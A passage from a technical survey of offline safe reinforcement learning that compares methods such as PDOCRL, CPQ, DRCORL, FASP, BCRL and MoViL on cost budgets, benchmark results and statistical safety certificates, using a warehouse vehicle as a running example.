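| One policy's true critic is a candidate | One | Complete runs | No |

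Complete runs help because they show which states follow one another, whereas the records in Foster and colleagues' proofs are separate transitions. Bellman completeness means that applying the exact update to any candidate critic gives another candidate. Unlike most assumptions about models, it can fail when candidates are added, for example by switching to a larger neural network, because the update may take a new candidate outside the set. Foster and colleagues also note that deterministic transitions avoid the problem. So does a log in which no action makes any next state much more likely than it is in the log as a whole.

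### Why training against a budget is harder

Primal-dual methods update a Lagrange multiplier λ after each round, using the current policy's estimated cost. Ko and colleagues point out that the intermediate policies may be far outside the logged data, even if the data would cover the final policy well.

Suppose training passes through the policy that always drives fast. The log and the known cost limits place its cost between 0.016 and 0.216, so the correct change in λ is proportional to a number between −0.034 and 0.166. The log therefore doesn't determine whether λ should rise or fall. If the algorithm uses the upper limit, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious, perhaps more than necessary. If it uses a low estimate, λ falls and training favors faster driving.

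With rewards alone, a low value estimate for an uncovered policy does no harm, because the optimizer picks another one. With a cost constraint, an error in one policy's estimated cost changes λ, which affects the next round for every policy, including those the log covers well. Requiring accurate cost estimates for every intermediate policy would mean the log must again cover all policies, which pessimism was supposed to make unnecessary.

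### Optimizing density ratios instead

Ko and colleagues propose an algorithm called PDOCRL that avoids these evaluations. Instead of asking for the cost of each new policy, it searches over density ratios w(s, a), which it limits to a known maximum C*. With the signs changed for a cost and b as the budget per decision, it looks for a balance point of

L = (1 − γ) Q(s₀, π) + (1/n) Σ w(sᵢ, aᵢ) [ r(sᵢ, aᵢ) − λ c(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ Q(s′ᵢ, π) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ] + λb.

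Q(s, π) is the average of Q over the policy's actions in state s. The algorithm chooses the weights w and the policy π to increase L, and the critic Q and the multiplier λ to reduce it. Pessimism comes from the critic, because the algorithm always uses the candidate that makes the current choices look worst. The change in λ depends on a weighted average of logged costs, whose sampling error is bounded because w can't exceed C*.

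Each round updates the weights by a small step, shifts the policy toward actions with high critic values, and then picks the critic and multiplier that reduce L most. All four updates are standard optimization problems.

The policy needs its own variable because recovering π(a | s) from w also requires the distribution μ of the log, which is usually unknown. Some earlier methods imitate the logged actions, weighted by w. Ko and colleagues construct a case in which this picks the wrong policy at least a quarter of the time, however large the log is, even though the weights would give the right policy if μ were known.

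A balance point, or saddle point, is a combination that neither side can improve on, but it can still give a bad policy. In Ko and colleagues' example, going left at the first junction earns 1 per step forever. Going right leads to a second junction, where left earns 2 per step and right earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, going left at the first junction is worth 1, and so is going right and then left, but going right twice is worth 0.

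Suppose the only candidate weights are those of the policy that goes left immediately, which are zero at the second junction. Suppose also that the only candidate critics are multiples of the best policy's critic, whose values are computed for a left turn at the second junction. These critics give going right first the same value as going left, and L doesn't penalize a second right turn because the weights there are zero. The policy worth 0 is therefore part of a saddle point, even though the candidates include the best policy, its weights and its critic.

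To rule this out, Ko and colleagues assume that the candidate critics include the true critic of every policy, both for the reward alone and for its combination with each constraint. The critic of the policy that goes right twice would show that it is worth nothing. Their guarantee needs three further assumptions:

- The log covers some optimal policy that meets the constraints, with density ratios of at most C*, and its weights are among the candidates.
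- Some policy meets every constraint with a margin of φ. This is known as Slater's condition, and it keeps the ideal λ at or below 1/φ.
- The candidate critics stay within a fixed range.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy then has an average reward per decision at most ε below the optimum and a cost at most b + ε, where ε is proportional to

C* (1/φ + 1/(1 − γ)) √( ln(N/δ) / n ).

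N is the number of constraints times the number of combinations of candidate weights, policies and critics. Halving ε takes four times as many records.

Ko and colleagues compare PDOCRL with two earlier methods, PDCA and WSAC. By their account, PDCA needs coverage of all policies, while WSAC works with partial coverage but must be given either μ or a reference policy. Both also require solving general min-max problems, for which no efficient method is known.

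On eight simulated robot tasks, PDOCRL was the only one of eight methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. Its average cost was 0.30 of the limit and its average reward was 0.30, both lower than the 0.82 and 0.52 from imitating only the safe runs. On the two ant tasks, it had no cost and almost no reward. On a drone task, its cost averaged 0.84 of the limit with a standard deviation of 1.01, so some results probably exceeded the limit. A version that had to recover the policy from the weights had an average cost of 1.96 times the limit.

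### Nearly within budget

A cost of b + ε is over the budget, and ε can be large for a log of realistic size. In the warehouse, C* is 3.3 for the policy that drives fast only on the open floor, and always driving slowly has zero cost, so φ is 0.05. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidates each for the weights, policies and critics, an ε of 0.01 requires about 2.4 billion records if the unstated constant in the formula is 1. Simple averages were enough to approve the same policy with 10,000 records, because there were only four kinds of decision and their shares were known. The theorem is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for calculating a safety margin.

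Engineers could train with a stricter budget of b − ε, so that the guarantee limits the cost to at most b. They would need to know the actual constant in the guarantee, and the log would have to cover a good policy that meets the stricter budget. Ko and colleagues mention the opposite adjustment, relaxing the constraint to create the margin φ when no policy has one. This is reasonable for a resource limit, but for a safety limit it allows more harm than the original budget did.

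The guarantee also covers only the average cost of a random mixture of policies, not the cost of any single one. PDOCRL returns one of its intermediate policies, drawn at random at the start of each run. If nine of ten policies cost 0.01 per decision and the tenth costs 0.41, the mixture averages 0.05, which meets the budget. But a company that draws one policy and keeps using it has a 10% chance of getting the one that costs about eight times the budget. Testing each policy separately would be safer than relying on the average.

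### What the uncertainty term rests on

The safety argument requires Γ to be valid for every pair the policy visits, including pairs with no records. Hoeffding's inequality can't provide a width when n = 0, so the warehouse table used the known maximum cost of 1 for those pairs. A smoothness limit could give a lower value if there is reason to believe it holds.

The wrong features can make the gap disappear, as with the candidate critics that ignored the width of the passage. Jin and colleagues' linear version calculates Γ from how often the log contains similar combinations of features. If those features left out width, the policy that always drives fast would get the open floor's upper limit of 0.049, which is just inside the budget.

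The linear version also pulls its estimates toward 0 where there is little data. Zero is the most pessimistic value for a reward between 0 and 1 but the most optimistic for a cost, so with costs, safety depends entirely on Γ being large enough. An engineer who reuses a reward algorithm for costs should therefore check what it returns for a pair with no records.

PDOCRL similarly needs its candidate critics to include the true critic of every policy, even policies that the log doesn't cover, and no held-out record can confirm that they do. But the formula for L uses immediate costs only for logged pairs, so those costs only need to be correct in the log. If a cost model inferred them from people's preferences, any error in their scale changes the constraint, and ε doesn't include that error.

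The learned cost can also be wrong for state-action pairs that are in the log. Jin and colleagues allow the logged actions to be chosen in any way, even adversarially, but they assume that the reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action. The warehouse log that doesn't record whether people are present breaks this assumption, so more records only narrow the error bound around a cost estimate that is too low.

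Finally, the log may not cover any policy that fits the budget. If every speed that drivers used in some part of the warehouse has a near-miss rate of at least 0.08, and the vehicle has to work there all day, every covered policy is over the budget of 0.05. A check against valid upper limits would then reject all of them, along with any uncovered policy whose cost could be as high as 1. The check should report that no policy passed, and the vehicle has to stop or hand over to a person. PDOCRL would still return a policy, because its theorem assumes that the log covers one that meets the constraints. Engineers therefore have to test that assumption separately, for example by checking before training that at least one simple policy has an upper limit within the budget.

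## Which algorithms make uncovered actions count as unsafe, and do they keep to the budget?

The safety argument for pessimism depends on an upper bound on cost that holds for every state-action pair the policy visits. A neural network does not provide such a bound, so practical algorithms use substitutes. Some raise the cost estimate where an action looks unfamiliar or where several critics disagree. Others learn only from logged actions, and still others check each action just before the policy takes it.

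### Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions

A simple approach is to penalize estimated cost with a Lagrange multiplier and require the policy to stay close to the behavior policy. Xu and colleagues point out that these two requirements can conflict when the log mixes safe and unsafe behavior. Suppose drivers chose an unsafe action half the time in some state, and the new policy's KL divergence from theirs must not exceed 0.01. The new policy then has to choose the unsafe action at least 43% of the time. Engineers could remove the unsafe runs from the log, but those runs often earned the most reward.

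The algorithm that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2021, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the closeness requirement and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Newer methods have overtaken it, but researchers still use it for comparison. CPQ starts by fitting a conditional variational autoencoder to the log. This model has an encoder, which turns an action in a given state into a probability distribution over a short code z, and a decoder, which reconstructs the action from the code. Training favors accurate reconstruction and pulls the codes toward a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). CPQ flags an action as unfamiliar if

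KL[ q(z | s, a) ‖ N(0, 1) ] ≥ d,

where q is the encoder's distribution and d is a threshold. For a code of one number with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is 0.125 if the mean is 0.5 and 4.5 if the mean is 3.

During training, CPQ draws several actions from the current policy in each logged state and keeps the flagged ones, written ã. It then trains the cost critic Q to minimize

average over the log of [ Q(s, a) − c − γ Q(s′, a′) ]² − α × average of Q(s, ã).

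The first term is the error in the ordinary critic update. The second pushes up the estimates for flagged actions. The weight α stops growing once those estimates average more than 1.5 times the budget.

The reward critic, G, then ignores future reward from any action whose estimated cost is over the budget b:

G(s, a) ← r + γ E[ 1{Q(s′, a′) ≤ b} G(s′, a′) ].

The factor 1{…} is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes G multiplied by the same kind of factor. An over-budget action therefore gets a value of 0, which is pessimistic because CPQ assumes that rewards are never negative. If rewards could be negative, an over-budget action might look better than a safe one.

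Xu and colleagues warn that raising some cost estimates distorts the critic, because the high values spread to nearby actions that the log covers. Suppose that drivers went at up to 1 m/s in the aisles, with a future cost of 0.1, and that CPQ raises the estimate for 1.2 m/s to 0.75. A critic that draws a straight line from 0.1 at 0.8 m/s to 0.75 at 1.2 m/s gives 0.43 at 1 m/s, more than four times the true cost. A Lagrange multiplier would penalize 1 m/s based on the full 0.43. CPQ only tests whether the estimate is within the budget, so with a budget of 0.5 it still accepts 1 m/s. This may explain why Xu and colleagues got poor results when they used the distorted critic with a multiplier. CPQ's test would still reject this safe speed if the distortion pushed its estimate slightly above 0.5.

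The proof that CPQ raises costs enough doesn't cover actions outside the support. When cost estimates are stored in a table, the loss raises the estimate for a flagged action by αν/(2β) per update, where ν is the probability of drawing that action from the flagged ones and β is its probability under the behavior policy. With α = 0.01 and ν = 1, the increase is 0.01 for β = 0.5 and 0.5 for β = 0.01. The formula is undefined at β = 0, and the theorem excludes this case by assuming that every flagged action has positive probability in the log. A neural network still returns an estimate for an action with β = 0, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate is high enough.

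The target of 1.5 times the budget also applies only to the average estimate across flagged actions. If half the flagged actions have estimates of 2.6 times the budget and the other half 0.6 times, the average is 1.6 times, so α stops growing even though half the flagged actions still pass the test.

CPQ's main weakness is that its detector can miss unfamiliar actions. In the warehouse, the encoder was trained on fast driving on the open floor and slow driving in the aisles. Fast driving in an aisle combines a familiar speed with a familiar place, and training does not force the encoder to give this combination an unusual code. Xu and colleagues also found that the detector sometimes flagged well-covered actions, which kept costs further below the limit than necessary. CPQ draws actions only in logged states, so it offers no protection once the vehicle has drifted into an unlogged one.

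### Critics that disagree

Guo and colleagues' method, DRCORL, uses disagreement between cost critics instead of a measure of how unfamiliar an action is. It trains several critics on the same log and estimates cost as the mean of their predictions plus k standard deviations, so a larger k is more cautious. Wu and colleagues did the same with k = 2. If the policy's estimated cost is below the budget by a set margin, DRCORL trains the policy only to increase reward. If it is above the budget by a set margin, DRCORL trains the policy only to reduce cost. Between those margins, it combines the reward and cost updates, and when they conflict, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

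The standard deviation measures how much the critics disagree, not how wrong they are. Suppose five critics estimate the near-miss probability of fast driving in an aisle at 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.0063, so with k = 2 the upper value is 0.033, which is under the budget of 0.05. If the true probability is 0.5, all five estimates are far too low. The critics could easily share such an error, because they all learned from the same open-floor records and networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in similar ways.

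DRCORL also keeps its policy close to the log. It first trains a diffusion model to imitate the behavior policy by turning random noise into realistic actions, then penalizes a simpler policy for departing from that model. The drift bound by Guo and colleagues shows the limit of this protection. It adds to the behavior policy's own cost, so if the log is over the budget, the bound can't show that the new policy is under it.

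The DRCORL experiments cover four simulated robots with speed limits. A policy that imitated the whole log had a safety cost between 4.4 and 19 times the budget. DRCORL's safety cost was between 0 and 0.89 times the budget, so its cost critics moved the policy away from the log's unsafe behavior.

### Inventing dangerous examples

Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, give the critics artificial examples of what to avoid. Their method, FASP, starts by scoring each logged pair by the worst cost that followed it within H steps:

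F(s, a) = E[ max over t < H of γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

With costs of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.95, a run's score is above 0.5 if a violation occurs within 14 steps, counting the current one. FASP trains a classifier to recognize state-action pairs with scores above 0.5. It also trains an autoencoder that generates new states and actions to match a given score and remaining cost.

FASP collects generated pairs that the classifier labels unsafe. It also uses the autoencoder to generate pairs for scores or remaining costs just outside the range in the log, and keeps those that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Training pushes the cost critic's average over all these pairs above one threshold and the reward critic's average below another. Unlike CPQ, FASP can therefore penalize unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions.

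Looking further ahead greatly reduced cost, but it also reduced reward. In a task where a car drives in a circle, lengthening the warning from one step to 14 cut cost from 2.40 times the budget to 0.02 times. Reward fell from 1.03 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is the best logged run. Too long a warning can stop the robot from doing its task. With a 32-step warning, an ant robot with a speed limit had no cost and a reward of 0.

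FASP's protection depends on which examples its autoencoder generates. CPQ tests actions that its current policy would take, but FASP's policy may take an uncovered action that resembles none of the generated examples. Given an unusual remaining cost, the autoencoder might generate odd sensor readings instead of fast driving in an aisle. If the log contains no violations, every score is 0 and the classifier has no unsafe examples to learn from.

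### Learning only from logged actions

An algorithm can avoid errors about unlogged actions during training by never asking a critic about them. *Beyond Hard Constraints* does this with budget-conditioned reachability, or BCRL. It uses an existing technique, implicit Q-learning, to learn the lowest future cost V(s) that logged actions can achieve from each state. The technique minimizes

average of weight × ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )² over logged pairs,

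where the weight is τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if it is below. If drivers chose equally often between two actions with future costs of 0 and 1, the solution is V = τ. Setting τ to 0.5 gives the average, and a smaller τ moves V toward the cost of the safer action. The critic's update is then Q(s, a) ← c + γ V(s′), which needs no action outside the log.

BCRL gives the policy a running budget δ and allows an action only if Q(s, a) ≤ δ. One way to update δ is to subtract each cost as it occurs and divide by γ, since later costs count for less. This works if each action has only one possible outcome, but it can fail if outcomes are random. Suppose δ is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state where V is 0.1 or one where V is 0.7. Then Q = 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the action is allowed. The next budget would be 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 in both states, so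 no action would be allowed in the second state, where V is 0.7.

BCRL therefore uses a different update when outcomes are uncertain:

δ′ = V(s′) + ( δ − Q(s, a) ) / γ.

The next budget is now 0.26 in the better state and 0.86 in the worse one, so both states have an allowed action. The average of the two, multiplied by 0.9, is still 0.5. Lower costs in lucky runs offset higher costs in unlucky ones, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* proves that any policy limited to allowed actions meets the budget on average.

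The proof needs exact values of V and Q, whereas BCRL learns both from the log. BCRL pairs each logged action with random budgets large enough for that action, then trains the policy to imitate these examples, with more weight on those that earn more. It doesn't check the policy's actions at run time, and the policy can still produce an unlogged action. For example, if some drivers passed an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that averages the two will steer into the obstacle.

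Imitation also limits how safe the policy can become. *Beyond Hard Constraints* tested BCRL on the most congested situations in ship records from the Singapore Strait, one of the few tests with real data. Maritime experts regard anything within 555 m of another vessel as too close, and the recorded captains were that close 30% of the time. BCRL reduced this to 26% and reached its destination in 88% of runs. Another method reduced it to 11%, but strayed far from the captains' routes and never reached its destination.

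COptiDICE (Lee et al., 2022) also works with logged pairs. It chooses density ratios that maximize the reward of the reweighted log within the budget, then trains a policy to match it. But the budget applies to the reweighted log, and the trained policy may behave differently.

### Checking each action at deployment

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a check while the policy runs. Their method, MoViL, aims for no violations at all and assumes that cost depends only on the state an action leads to. It looks for the feasible set described earlier, whose states Wang and Zhang call viable. The search starts with K₀, the set of all states without a violation, and shrinks it step by step:

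Kₖ₊₁ = the states in Kₖ from which some action is certain to lead to a state in Kₖ.

The warehouse vehicle 1.5 m from a shelf is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². If each step lasts half a second and the vehicle brakes fully, it travels 0.875 m in the first step and 0.625 m in the second, and then hits the shelf. Its starting state is therefore in K₀ and K₁ but not in K₂.

When MoViL has only a log, it trains a classifier at each round to estimate how often the logged actions in a state led safely to the previous round's set. It keeps states where the estimate is at least 0.1, and any state from which the log shows a long enough safe run. If drivers avoided a collision in only 5% of similar cases, MoViL will normally drop the state, even though an escape exists. Wang and Zhang prove that the learned set contains only viable states if outcomes are certain and the classifier's error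 stays within specified limits for every state still under consideration. Like other theorems of this kind, this one requires the limits to hold even for states with no records.

MoViL's sets were tested on a simulated car that steers around an obstacle, where the right answer could be computed. MoViL wrongly counted only 0.42% of the doomed states as viable. But the log was built from widely spread positions and steering choices, so the test shows how accurate MoViL is when coverage is good.

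At deployment, a separate policy proposes an action. It imitates the top fifth, by reward, of the low-cost logged runs. Two networks estimate the probability that the action leads safely to a viable state, and MoViL takes the action if both estimates are at least 0.99. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the lowest estimated cost from the proposed one and nine random variations of it.

This check tests an action's predicted danger but not whether the logs cover it. The two networks learn only from logged pairs, and unlike CPQ and FASP, their training does not try to lower the scores of unlogged pairs. If all logged driving in the warehouse was safe, the networks may well score fast driving in an aisle above 0.99. The main protection against uncovered actions is that the imitating policy seldom proposes them.

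The fallback is weaker still, because MoViL doesn't apply the 0.99 test to the action it finally takes. Choosing the lowest of ten cost estimates also favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Consistent with this, when Wang and Zhang always chose the action with the lowest estimated cost, the average cost on eight tasks was higher than with the full method, and reward was much lower.

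### The benchmark

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from DSRL, the suite of 38 simulated tasks described at the start. Its creators made the logs by running safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulators, so the logs mix cautious and reckless behavior. The tasks come from three simulators:

- Safety-Gymnasium provides 21 tasks. In most of them, a simple robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes objects around hazards, and in five a walking or swimming robot has a speed limit.
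- Bullet-Safety-Gym provides eight tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or ant follows a corridor or circle without leaving the safe area.
- MetaDrive provides nine driving tasks with three types of road and three levels of traffic. Collisions and leaving the road have a cost.

Researchers train a policy on a log, run it in the same simulator and report its normalized cost, which is its average total cost per episode divided by the budget. A value of at most 1 means the policy is within budget. Normalized reward is 0 for the lowest reward in the log and 1 for the highest.

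Budgets vary between papers. *Beyond Hard Constraints* averages its results over three budgets per task, while Wang and Zhang allow a total cost of 10 per episode throughout, as do Guo and colleagues in their main comparison. The table shows how many tasks were within budget in each paper's results. LSPC first learns a cautious policy, then looks for more reward near it.

| Method | *Beyond Hard Constraints* | Wang and Zhang | Tao and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
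|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 38 of 38 (BCRL) | 17 of 17 (MoViL) | 9 of 9 (FASP) | 4 of 4 (DRCORL) |
| CPQ | 19 of 37 | 13 of 17 | 5 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| COptiDICE | 8 of 38 | not tested | 3 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| LSPC | 20 of 38 | 9 of 17 | not tested | not tested |
| Copying only the safe runs | 31 of 38 | not tested | 7 of 9 | not tested |

Each paper's own method stays within budget on every task, and no other method in the table does. BCRL has the widest test, with 38 tasks, and both versions of its budget update stayed within budget on all of them, even the simple version that assumes outcomes are certain.

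Copying only the safe runs does better than CPQ or COptiDICE, even though it doesn't treat uncovered actions specially, but it needs a log that contains whole runs within the budget. In the PROCO experiments, where copying safe records failed on every task, the log probably still contained the safe beginnings of runs that ended in violations. Copying also earns less reward on some tasks, such as the driving tasks, where it averaged 0.18 compared with 0.69 for BCRL.

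A policy can also stay within budget by doing almost nothing. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, CPQ earned a negative normalized reward, meaning less than the worst run in the log, on 11 of the 19 tasks where it was within budget, including all nine driving tasks.

### Where the papers disagree

Results for the same method on the same task can differ widely between papers. For the hopping robot with a speed limit, CPQ's normalized cost is 0.00 according to Guo and colleagues, 2.11 in *Beyond Hard Constraints* and 15.31 according to Tao and colleagues. Dividing by a different budget can't turn 0 into 15, so the trained policies must have behaved differently.

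*Beyond Hard Constraints* and Wang and Zhang both report CPQ results for seven of the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, and they disagree on whether CPQ is within budget on four of them:

| Task | CPQ's cost in *Beyond Hard Constraints* | CPQ's cost in Wang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Car, corridor | 1.79 | 0.52 |
| Drone, corridor | 3.52 | 0.44 |
| Ball, circle | 0.76 | 4.37 |
| Car, circle | 0.33 | 4.48 |

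Neither paper's figures are consistently higher, so a stricter budget in one of them can't explain all the differences. Different settings and random variation between training runs probably contribute.

Settings may also explain why two papers report different costs for the Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired reward and cost. On the same four speed-limit tasks, *Beyond Hard Constraints* reports costs between 0.01 and 0.61, while Guo and colleagues report costs between 1.12 and 6.04. Guo and colleagues say they used the default settings without tuning them. Their stricter budget could also explain part of the gap.

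### Does a better cost critic matter?

Some results suggest that these methods are less sensitive to errors in the cost model than the theory implies. Stopping BCRL's cost-critic training early raised violations only slightly. One likely reason is that the critic only decides which budgets go with which logged actions. The policy then imitates those actions, so a worse critic is unlikely to lead it to actions outside the data. Wang and Zhang found that MoViL did about as well on three tasks when they trained its safety networks on a quarter of the data.

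A random quarter of a log still contains most kinds of behavior in the whole log, so this test, like the one with early stopping, doesn't isolate errors outside the logged data.

BCRL can also be very sensitive to other choices. In the task where a ball rolls along a corridor, raising τ for the cost critic from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the normalized cost from 0.07 to 3.09. Raising the corresponding setting for the reward critic from 0.5 to 0.6 increased it to 3.30. Each of these seemingly minor changes took the policy from well within budget to more than three times the budget. The main results for this task match the low-cost settings.

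### What a good score leaves open

DSRL's logs contain many violations. Tao and colleagues found that policies imitating the whole log went over budget on all nine of their tasks, at 1.25 to 13.1 times the limit. The critics learn what is unsafe from these violations, and some of the same algorithms did badly without them in the PROCO experiments.

The costs in DSRL are also exact, because the simulator calculates them by a fixed rule. The benchmark therefore tests whether an algorithm can estimate long-run cost from correct immediate costs. It doesn't test what happens when immediate costs learned from people's preferences have the wrong scale or omit a kind of harm.

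A normalized cost doesn't show how often the policy took uncovered actions, so a method may score well because it handles them correctly or because it never takes any. The average can also hide bad results. On one of the button-pressing tasks, BCRL's average cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, so some results were far over the limit. Averaging over three budgets can hide violations too, since a low cost under the loosest budget can offset a violation of the strictest.

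For someone who has only a log, the most serious limitation is that researchers can use the simulator to choose between policies. The original work on LSPC tested the policy every 20,000 steps during a million steps of training, so it could pick the best of about 50 versions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* found that LSPC went over budget on 18 of 38 tasks when it used only the final version. When it instead ran the versions in the simulator and picked the best, every environment in that comparison had a safe policy. A hospital or warehouse could make the same selection only by trying the versions, including the unsafe ones, on real patients or in real aisles.

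## Can a statistical certificate replace trust in the cost model?

A statistical certificate is a statement that a specified risk is below a limit, with a stated probability of being wrong. It depends on a modest number of checked outcomes, not on the accuracy of a cost model, and its usefulness depends on which risk it bounds.

| What the certificate covers | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
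| The training data | At most 25% of the runs that the policy imitates went over budget | Labels for a random sample of logged runs |
| A policy under the logged conditions | The average cost is at most 0.05 in situations like those in the log | Logged outcomes and overlap |
| The policy as deployed | At most 5% of the policy's runs go over budget | Runs of the policy itself |

### Certifying the training data

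Haroon and Fleming certify the training data. Their method, Certified Safety Curation, selects logged runs that are safe enough to imitate. They train a safety value from comparisons of short clips and score each run by averaging that value over all its states. A higher score should mean a safer run. They then check the scores against 200 labels, each recording only whether a run went over its budget.

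This check is a form of Learn-then-Test calibration, a general method from *Learn then Test* (2021). Engineers train a model any way they like and list some candidate settings. For each setting, they use separate labeled data to test the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and they accept the setting only if they can reject that hypothesis. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), this controls the risk regardless of the model's quality or the data's distribution.

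In Certified Safety Curation, the setting is a threshold on the score:

1. Fix a list of twelve thresholds. The strictest keeps the top 15% of runs, and the loosest keeps the top 70%.
2. Draw 200 runs at random from the log and label them.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, count the labeled runs above it and the unsafe ones among them.
4. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few unsafe runs if just over 25% of all the runs above the threshold were unsafe.
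5. If this probability is at most 10%, the threshold passes, and the next one is tested. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.
6. Train a policy to imitate the runs above that threshold.

The probability in step 4 comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Suppose the log has 2,000 runs, so the strictest threshold keeps 300, and 30 of these have labels. If 76 of the 300 were unsafe, the chance of finding at most four unsafe runs among the 30 would be 8%, and at most five, 18%. The threshold therefore passes with four unsafe runs but not with five.

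The exact guarantee is

P( a threshold passes, and more than a share α of the selected runs are unsafe ) ≤ δ,

with α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. The probability is over the random choice of runs to label. Twelve tests with a 10% error rate might seem to allow a larger total error, but the fixed order prevents this. Consider the first threshold on the list whose selection really is more than 25% unsafe. The method can return a bad threshold only if this one passes, which has a probability of at most 10%.

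The proof holds even if the score is useless. Such a score leaves unsafe runs in every selection, so the method will usually certify none of the selections. When Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30% of the clip comparisons, the selections became slightly worse, but the method issued no false certificates. The certificate therefore replaces trust in the learned value with trust in the 200 labels. In the experiments, those labels came from the benchmark's exact cost function. If they came from a human judge who overlooks near misses with pedestrians, the method would certify runs that contain them.

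### Results on fifteen tasks

The method's policies stayed within budget on twelve of fifteen tasks from the DSRL benchmark, but it issued a certificate for only four of the fifteen. For the other eleven, it fell back on a cautious selection and reported it as uncertified, so eight of the twelve safe policies had no certificate. With α raised to 0.40, it certified eight of the nine tasks that Haroon and Fleming studied most closely.

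Imitating every run known to be within budget also gave twelve safe policies, but this requires a label for every run in the log. A classifier trained on 200 labels and no comparisons gave eleven. The comparisons therefore added little safety, though they left all 200 labels available for the check.

Some refusals occur because the labels are strict, treating a cost of 26 against a budget of 25 the same as a cost of 500. Others occur because of the logged data. If every selection on the list is more than 25% unsafe, a certificate is unlikely however many labels are used. If the cleanest selection is only slightly below 25%, the method needs many labels. On one task, the cleanest selection was 12.7 percentage points below 25%, and 140 labels gave an even chance of a certificate. On another, it was 3.7 points below, and the same chance required about 1,060 labels.

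The guarantee also leaves open how often a certificate is wrong once the method has issued it. Haroon and Fleming repeated the labeling step thousands of times to find out:

| Task | Labelings that led to a certificate | Wrong certificates, as a share of those issued |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 100% |

On PointGoal2, no selection is clean enough, so any certificate is wrong and appears only when the labeled sample happens to be cleaner than the log. The formal guarantee still holds because this happens in only 5% of labelings. Haroon and Fleming suggest dividing δ by an estimate of how often the method certifies. For PointGoal1, where δ is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.65, this limits the chance that an issued certificate is wrong to about 15%.

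### From clean data to a safe policy

Averaging over a run matters because the learned value is reliable for whole runs but not for single steps. On held-out clips, it agreed with the true costs in 80% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the task. These comparisons were fairly easy because each paired a clip from the lowest-cost quarter with one from the highest-cost quarter. Haroon and Fleming also trained the value from several random starting points and compared the 1% of steps that each version rated most highly. The overlap between two versions ranged from 39% to 92%.

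Selecting whole runs also keeps sequences of safe actions together. Haroon and Fleming prove this with a simple corridor in which each step offers a safe and a risky action. Suppose a fifth of the logged runs come from an expert who always acts safely, and in the rest, 70% of actions are safe. Safe actions then make up 76% of the log. A policy that imitates single steps, with 20 times as much weight on safe ones, acts safely 98.4% of the time, so only 21% of its 100-step runs are safe throughout. A policy that imitates only the runs without a risky action is always safe.

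The certificate bounds the share of unsafe runs in the training set, but it does not bound the policy's cost. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the runs selected for training were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on runs within budget went over budget on three of twenty tasks. Small errors in imitating the selected runs can take a policy into states that none of those runs contain.

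A standard bound on how much imitation can raise the expected cost above that of the data is too loose to help. The bound is 2T²c_max ε, where T is the number of steps, c_max is the largest cost per step and ε is the average difference between the policy's action probabilities and those in the data. With 1,000 steps, c_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 2,000, but the policy's total cost can never exceed 1,000.

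Clean data can still help other algorithms. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on several selections for each of the four certified tasks, and all 36 resulting policies stayed within budget. On two of these tasks, the same algorithm had gone almost 50% over budget when trained on the full log.

### Conformal calibration from the beginning

A second kind of certificate concerns outcomes under a policy. Many such certificates use conformal prediction, which turns a model's prediction into a limit with a known error rate. Suppose a cost model predicts the total cost of a warehouse shift, and engineers hold out 99 logged shifts from training. They score each of these shifts by subtracting its predicted cost from its actual cost, then add the 95th smallest score to the predicted cost of a new shift. If that score is 3 and the predicted cost is 2, the upper limit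 is 5.

The new shift's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the limit holds with at least 95% probability. *PERRY* (2025) notes that this argument requires only exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 shifts is equally likely. A poor cost model produces large scores and a loose limit, but the limit is still valid.

The 95% is an average over all shifts. If a fifth of shifts are at night, the limit could hold for 100% of day shifts but only 75% of night shifts.

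A new policy breaks exchangeability, because its shifts differ systematically from the logged ones. The usual remedy is to weight the logged scores. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes the basic version, in which only the circumstances change. Record i counts for a share

pᵢ = wᵢ / ( w₁ + … + wₙ + wₙ₊₁ ),

where wᵢ says how much more common its circumstances are under the new conditions than in the log. The new case has a share too, pₙ₊₁, which the method places on an infinitely high score because the real score is unknown. The limit is the lowest score at which the shares, added up from the bottom, reach 95%.

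A finite upper limit requires enough overlap between the logged data and the new case. If 99 logged cases each have a weight of 1 and the new case has a weight of 10, the new case's share is 10/109, or 9.2%. The logged cases hold the other 90.8%, which is less than the required 95%, so the upper limit is infinite. For fast driving in a 2 m aisle, the true weight is infinite, so conformal prediction can give a finite limit only if the weight model wrongly ignores the aisle's width.

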